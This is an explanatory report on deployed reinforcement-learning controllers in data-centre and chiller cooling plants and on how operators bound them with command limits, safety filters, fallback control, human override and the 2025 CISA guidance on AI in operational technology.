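Operators keep learning controllers within limits mainly through safeguards outside the learned policy. They restrict the commands it may send, have the plant's own control system check each command, and return to conventional control when something goes wrong. In the best-documented deployments, all in cooling, these safeguards could guarantee limits on commands but not on temperatures. In 2025, nine government agencies issued voluntary guidance that takes a similar approach. They ask for safe operating bounds and a way to return to conventional control, but not for proof that a controller can never break a limit.

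### Learned controllers in real cooling plants

Four reports describe learned controllers that acted on real equipment instead of only advising its operators. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system at Google that chooses new data-centre cooling settings every five minutes. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of a related system, BCOOLER, on two chiller plants, one at a university and one in a building with shops, flats and a clinic. *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (Meta, 2024) covers a pilot in which a policy set the airflow into data centres. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that controlled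 the air-cooling units in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China.

| Plant | Time under learned control | Reported saving | Reported record on limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres (Gamble and Gao) | Some months by August 2018 | About 30% of the energy per unit of cooling | No violation figures |
| Two chiller plants (Luo and colleagues) | Alternate days for three months each | 9% and 13% of energy | Broken at a rate comparable to the conventional controller's |
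| Meta data centres (Meta) | Pilot from 2021 | 20% of supply-fan energy, 4% of water | Temperatures "never went out of spec" |
| Two server rooms in China (Zhan and colleagues) | Over 2,000 hours in 2024 | 14% to 21% of air-side cooling energy | No violations |

All of these figures are self-reported. Google and Meta measured their own systems, employees of the building-controls company Trane helped write the chiller study, and the Chinese data centre's operator helped write and fund the study conducted there. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review of the field, finds that evidence from deployments hasn't kept pace with the sophistication of the algorithms.

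The chiller study has the strongest design. Luo and colleagues alternated daily between BCOOLER and Trane's rule-based controller, discarded the two hours after each switch, and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. They had tuned the rule-based controller beforehand, which made it harder to beat. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still classifies the work as two field experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout.

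The savings in the Chinese data centre are less certain. The largest, 20% and 21%, come from comparing runs in October and November with a conventional baseline from two days in May. The figures also cover only the energy used by the air-cooling units. The learned policy ran their fans more slowly and opened their cold-water valves slightly further, which Zhan and colleagues note can marginally increase energy use elsewhere in the cooling system.

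Meta's 20% cut in fan energy requires only about 7% less airflow, because fan power rises roughly with the cube of fan speed. The policy therefore probably stayed close to the old settings, which makes a good temperature record less surprising.

Evidence from power grids is more limited. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* describes a prototype for voltage control in the control centre of Jiangsu Electric Power Company in China. It uses soft actor-critic, which adds a bonus for randomness, and exchanges data with the company's energy management system every five minutes. The reported results come from numerical studies on snapshots of the real grid. They show that the policy can propose useful actions in under 20 milliseconds, but not that it has kept a live grid within its voltage limits.

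### How model-free the deployed systems are

Google's data-centre system uses neural networks to predict how each combination of settings would affect future energy use, then picks the best combination that meets its safety constraints. This description could fit either reinforcement learning or predictive control. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count the system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source. Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at Google or its subsidiary DeepMind, provide some first-hand evidence that it is, describing BCOOLER's core reinforcement learning algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres.

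BCOOLER is hard to classify as model-free or model-based. Its networks learn from past operation to estimate the average power use over the next 15 minutes for any proposed set of commands. For each sensor whose readings must stay within a limit, they also estimate the highest or lowest reading in that period. The program then scores up to 100,000 candidate commands and chooses among them. It learns about energy use in a model-free way, has no physical model of the building and doesn't predict the plant's full next state. But its forecast of how a temperature will respond to a command is a partial model of the plant.

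Meta gives its learner much more information, using a physics-based simulator that its engineers built from each building's geometry, materials and equipment. During training, the simulator starts from recorded conditions and runs different airflow settings, and the best-scoring settings become examples for the policy to learn from. The policy therefore never has to explore in a working data centre, which Meta considered a risk to service and thermal safety.

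Zhan and colleagues rejected simulators because they considered accurate ones too costly to build and the remaining errors too large. Instead, they used *offline* reinforcement learning, which trains on a fixed set of past operating records. They also trained a network to represent how heat moves through the room. It condenses about 80 measurements into a more useful form and discourages actions inconsistent with a basic symmetry of physics, but the controller doesn't use it to plan.

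They also write that methods trained in simulators have had almost no success in real data centres. Meta's pilot is a counterexample, but its policy set only the airflow, while their policy controlled up to 22 fan speeds and valve openings at once.

### Limits on commands and limits on sensors

Luo and colleagues' controller, BCOOLER, had to respect 59 limits on commands and 24 on sensor readings. A command limit might keep a chiller's temperature setting between 40 and 52 °F (4 to 11 °C). BCOOLER never breaks a command limit, because it generates only candidate commands that meet all 59.

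A limit on a sensor depends on how the plant responds, so BCOOLER relies on its forecasts. Ten networks with the same design each predict the reading, and the program keeps a candidate only if

$$\mu+\alpha\sigma\le u.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average prediction, $\sigma$ measures how much the networks' predictions differ, and $u$ is the limit. Luo and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1. If prediction errors followed a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, a candidate that only just satisfied this rule would break the limit about 16% of the time. The real figure could be higher, since ten networks trained on the same data can all make the same error.

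Early versions had a more basic fault. The rule-based controller had kept many settings constant for months, so the networks could predict its records well without using those settings. A filter based on such a network would approve or reject all candidates together, regardless of their effects on the plant. Ordinary prediction error didn't reveal the problem, much as it didn't reveal the weakness of Dalal and colleagues' safety layer.

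Luo and colleagues found the fault by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling engineers expected. They then selected the network's inputs more carefully, and in some cases accepted a larger average error so that the network would respond to commands. They also trained the network only on BCOOLER's own records, although the rule-based controller had produced about ten times as much data. This required experimenting on the working plant, where BCOOLER made an exploratory choice 5% of the time, about 14 times in a full day of control.

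They also report trouble with both penalties and hard constraints. The building managers permitted small violations of the sensor limits, but getting specific penalty values for these violations was very hard. Future readings could not be guaranteed, partly because of random influences such as the weather, so BCOOLER stays within the sensor limits only if its predictions are correct.

Writing down BCOOLER's limits took a long time and repeated adjustment with Trane and the building managers. The managers could recognise a violation when they saw one but had never had to list every limit in mathematical form. Some limits conflicted, which left BCOOLER with no permitted action. Others forbade actions that the rule-based controller took routinely, and the engineers relaxed them.

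The violation record is hard to interpret because both controllers broke some limits that the engineers had set too tightly, so a violation didn't necessarily mean danger. BCOOLER did about as well as the conventional controller on the same list of limits, but this doesn't show that either was safe in every condition that might arise in the plant.

Zhan and colleagues relied on a penalty for their temperature limit. For a sensor reading $T$ and a threshold $\rho$, their reward subtracts a multiple of

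$$\ln\left(1+e^{T-\rho}\right).$$

With temperatures in degrees Celsius, the penalty is about 0.05 three degrees below the threshold, 0.69 at the threshold and 1.31 one degree above it. The penalty starts to grow before the temperature reaches the threshold, but the policy can still accept higher temperatures to save energy.

Their result is the best evidence from a working plant that a penalty can be good enough in practice. The policy kept the air entering the servers well below the 25 °C threshold in all tests. But 2,000 hours without a violation are compatible with up to about 13 violations a year, even if the hours were independent. The threshold was also 2 °C below the top of ASHRAE's recommended range, so a small violation would probably not have harmed the servers.

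To make the task harder, the team lowered the temperature threshold to 22 °C on a physical test rig with 22 servers and ran each controller for six hours at each of three server loads. The temperature never exceeded the threshold under their policy, but it did under two other learned controllers, including one that an earlier team had designed for data-centre cooling. A learned controller can therefore break a temperature limit on real hardware within hours, though these tests don't measure how often that would happen in a commercial data centre.

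### Who can take over, and when

Google began with a system that only made recommendations. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that data-centre managers decided whether to follow them, and that this cut the energy used for cooling by around 40%. According to Gamble and Gao, the operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked for a system that could act on its own.

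The move to direct control came with eight safety mechanisms. Several of them act before a command reaches the equipment:

- The system discards any action if it has low confidence in the prediction.
- It checks the chosen action against a list of safety constraints that the operators wrote.
- The data centre's local control system checks the action again, against its own constraints.

Other safeguards act after the learned controller violates a constraint. The system monitors the plant continuously and, if it detects a violation, moves gradually to a neutral state to prevent sudden changes. Operators can also take over at any time, and conventional rules then run the plant. The automatic handover is useful, but it does not prevent the violation that triggers it.

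Gamble and Gao also confined the system to a narrower operating range than it could have used, and they acknowledge that this reduced energy savings. The narrower range may partly explain why direct control saved about 30% while the earlier advisory system saved around 40%, although the two figures may not use the same baseline.

Trane's controller was in charge at first, and the building accepted BCOOLER's commands only after an operator turned on a switch. The building management system could still change a command that failed its safety checks. Control returned to Trane's rules automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted action. Either company could also disable BCOOLER, and Trane then had to turn the switch back on by hand.

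The operator of the Chinese data centre first let the policy control 4 of the 11 air-cooling units in a room, then 6, and finally all 11. In the longest continuous test, which lasted 14 days, the policy controlled only 4. While most units remained under conventional control, they could have compensated for some of the learned policy's mistakes. Meta's account describes no override or fallback, but its policy controlled only the airflow setting.

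A fallback works only if someone knows a safe action. Cooling plants usually have one, according to Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues (2017) in *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization*, a study motivated by Google's data centres. Running the fans and water flow very high is expensive, but it keeps the cold air below its limit and brings the hall back from routine violations, though not from a major equipment failure. Their method starts near this safe action and gradually tries actions further from it while learning a model of the plant. They tested it on a simplified model of data-centre cooling, not in a working plant.

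A power grid has no single setting that is always safe to fall back on, because the right battery action depends on whether the frequency is too high or too low. A fallback controller for a grid therefore has to respond to the grid's current state, and engineers have to prove or test that it responds well.

### Do outer layers make limits inside the controller unnecessary?

Most plants also have protection separate from the controller, including relays and *interlocks*. An interlock blocks dangerous combinations of actions, such as starting a chiller when no water is flowing. An engineer could argue that with this protection and a fallback controller, it doesn't matter whether the learned policy can break a limit.

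The argument is fairly strong for a server hall. Suppose the hall is at 25 °C with a limit of 27 °C and warms by at most 0.1 °C a minute. It would take at least 20 minutes to reach the limit, so a supervisor that checks the temperature every five minutes has at least three chances to switch to full cooling. If full cooling always works, the hall will not overheat, however unreliable the policy is.

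On a fast plant, the supervisor may act too late. In the unstable battery example, even full power can't reliably correct a frequency deviation above 0.06 Hz, so a fallback that takes over at 0.08 Hz may not keep the deviation within the 0.1 Hz limit.

Lowering the switching point doesn't solve this. Deviations in that example grow by half at each step. If the deviation is 0.05 Hz and the policy uses the battery's full 0.05 Hz in the wrong direction, just as the worst disturbance adds 0.02 Hz, the next deviation is

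$$1.5\times0.05+0.05+0.02=0.145.$$

The supervisor has to check each action before the battery carries it out and identify which states the fallback can still recover from. A supervisor that does both is a safety filter, which is the kind of constraint this outer layer was supposed to replace.

A relay can still protect equipment after a limit has been broken by disconnecting it, but this may interrupt service. Suppose a learned policy saves a data centre $150,000 a year and each protective shutdown costs $500,000. One extra shutdown every three years would cost more than the policy saves. On a grid, the harm can also spread to other plants, as it did in the Iberian blackout.

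Outer layers can also fail along with the controller if they share its sensors. In one of Luo and colleagues' examples, the water leaving a chiller read 2 °F warmer on the chiller's own sensor than on the main supply pipe's sensor. BCOOLER learned that it could set the chiller to 47 °F and still meet a 45 °F limit on the main sensor. This was efficient if the main sensor was right, but if that sensor was faulty, the water would have been too warm and a safety check that relied on the same sensor would not have detected the error.

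Protection outside the controller is needed because a filter inside it protects only against the disturbances and faults in the filter's model. A relay with its own sensor responds to the voltage at its terminals, whatever caused it. But the relay is a last resort, and a controller that rarely triggers it is much more valuable to the operator than one that depends on it.

### What the official guidance asks for

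The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), with the FBI, the National Security Agency, and cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. *Operational technology* means the systems that monitor and control physical equipment, including industrial controls and building management systems. The guidance focuses on machine learning and explicitly includes reinforcement learning.

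It creates no legal duties, and any operator who follows it does so voluntarily. Its recommendations on control are close to what Google and Trane had already done:

- Operators should set safe operating bounds and watch for signs that the AI system's behaviour is drifting.
- They should decide in advance when to return to a system without AI, and make sure that conventional automation or manual control can take over.
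- They should add the new ways in which an AI system can fail to their existing safety procedures and emergency plans.
- They should test the system away from the working plant first, and later with real hardware connected.

The guidance does not require hard constraints. A policy trained with penalties could satisfy it with good monitoring and a reliable fallback, even though the policy might sometimes break a limit, while a policy with a mathematically proven filter would still need a fallback. The agencies aim to reduce the risk and limit the damage when an AI system fails, and they assume some incidents will happen anyway.

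CISA and its partners are more cautious than Google was about letting AI act by itself. Their guidance recommends limiting active control by AI without a *human in the loop*, a person who can review or stop its decisions, and warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. A person can review each decision in a cooling plant that changes its settings every five minutes, but can't approve each action of a battery that acts every 0.05 seconds. For the battery, people would have to set the limits in advance and decide which events should return control to them. The guidance allows for this by suggesting safety thresholds and readings from alternative sensors as points where a person can intervene.

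Human oversight may also weaken over time. The agencies warn that staff who rely on AI can lose the skills to run equipment manually, and that false alarms can distract them. An operator who has not run a chiller plant by hand for two years may struggle to take over when the learned controller fails. The agencies recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as separate sensors or a voltage reading.

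To keep attackers out, CISA and its partners recommend designs that send data out of the plant's network without giving an outside AI system lasting access to it. This could make a system like Google's harder to build, because a cloud-based controller that acts every five minutes must send commands back into that network. An operator could avoid this problem by running the trained policy on a computer at the plant, which would also remove the risk of losing control when the connection fails.

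Technical standards offer little more guidance so far. The agencies say that international AI standards mostly address ordinary information technology, not the control of physical equipment. The three documents they highlight, all from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, cover cyber security and data supply chains. The agencies also caution that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards that already apply to critical infrastructure.

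Older standards, such as IEC 61508, matter most when a plant relies on the learned controller for safety. The plant must still meet the limits that apply to the plant itself, such as the European ranges for grid frequency and voltage, whichever kind of controller it uses.
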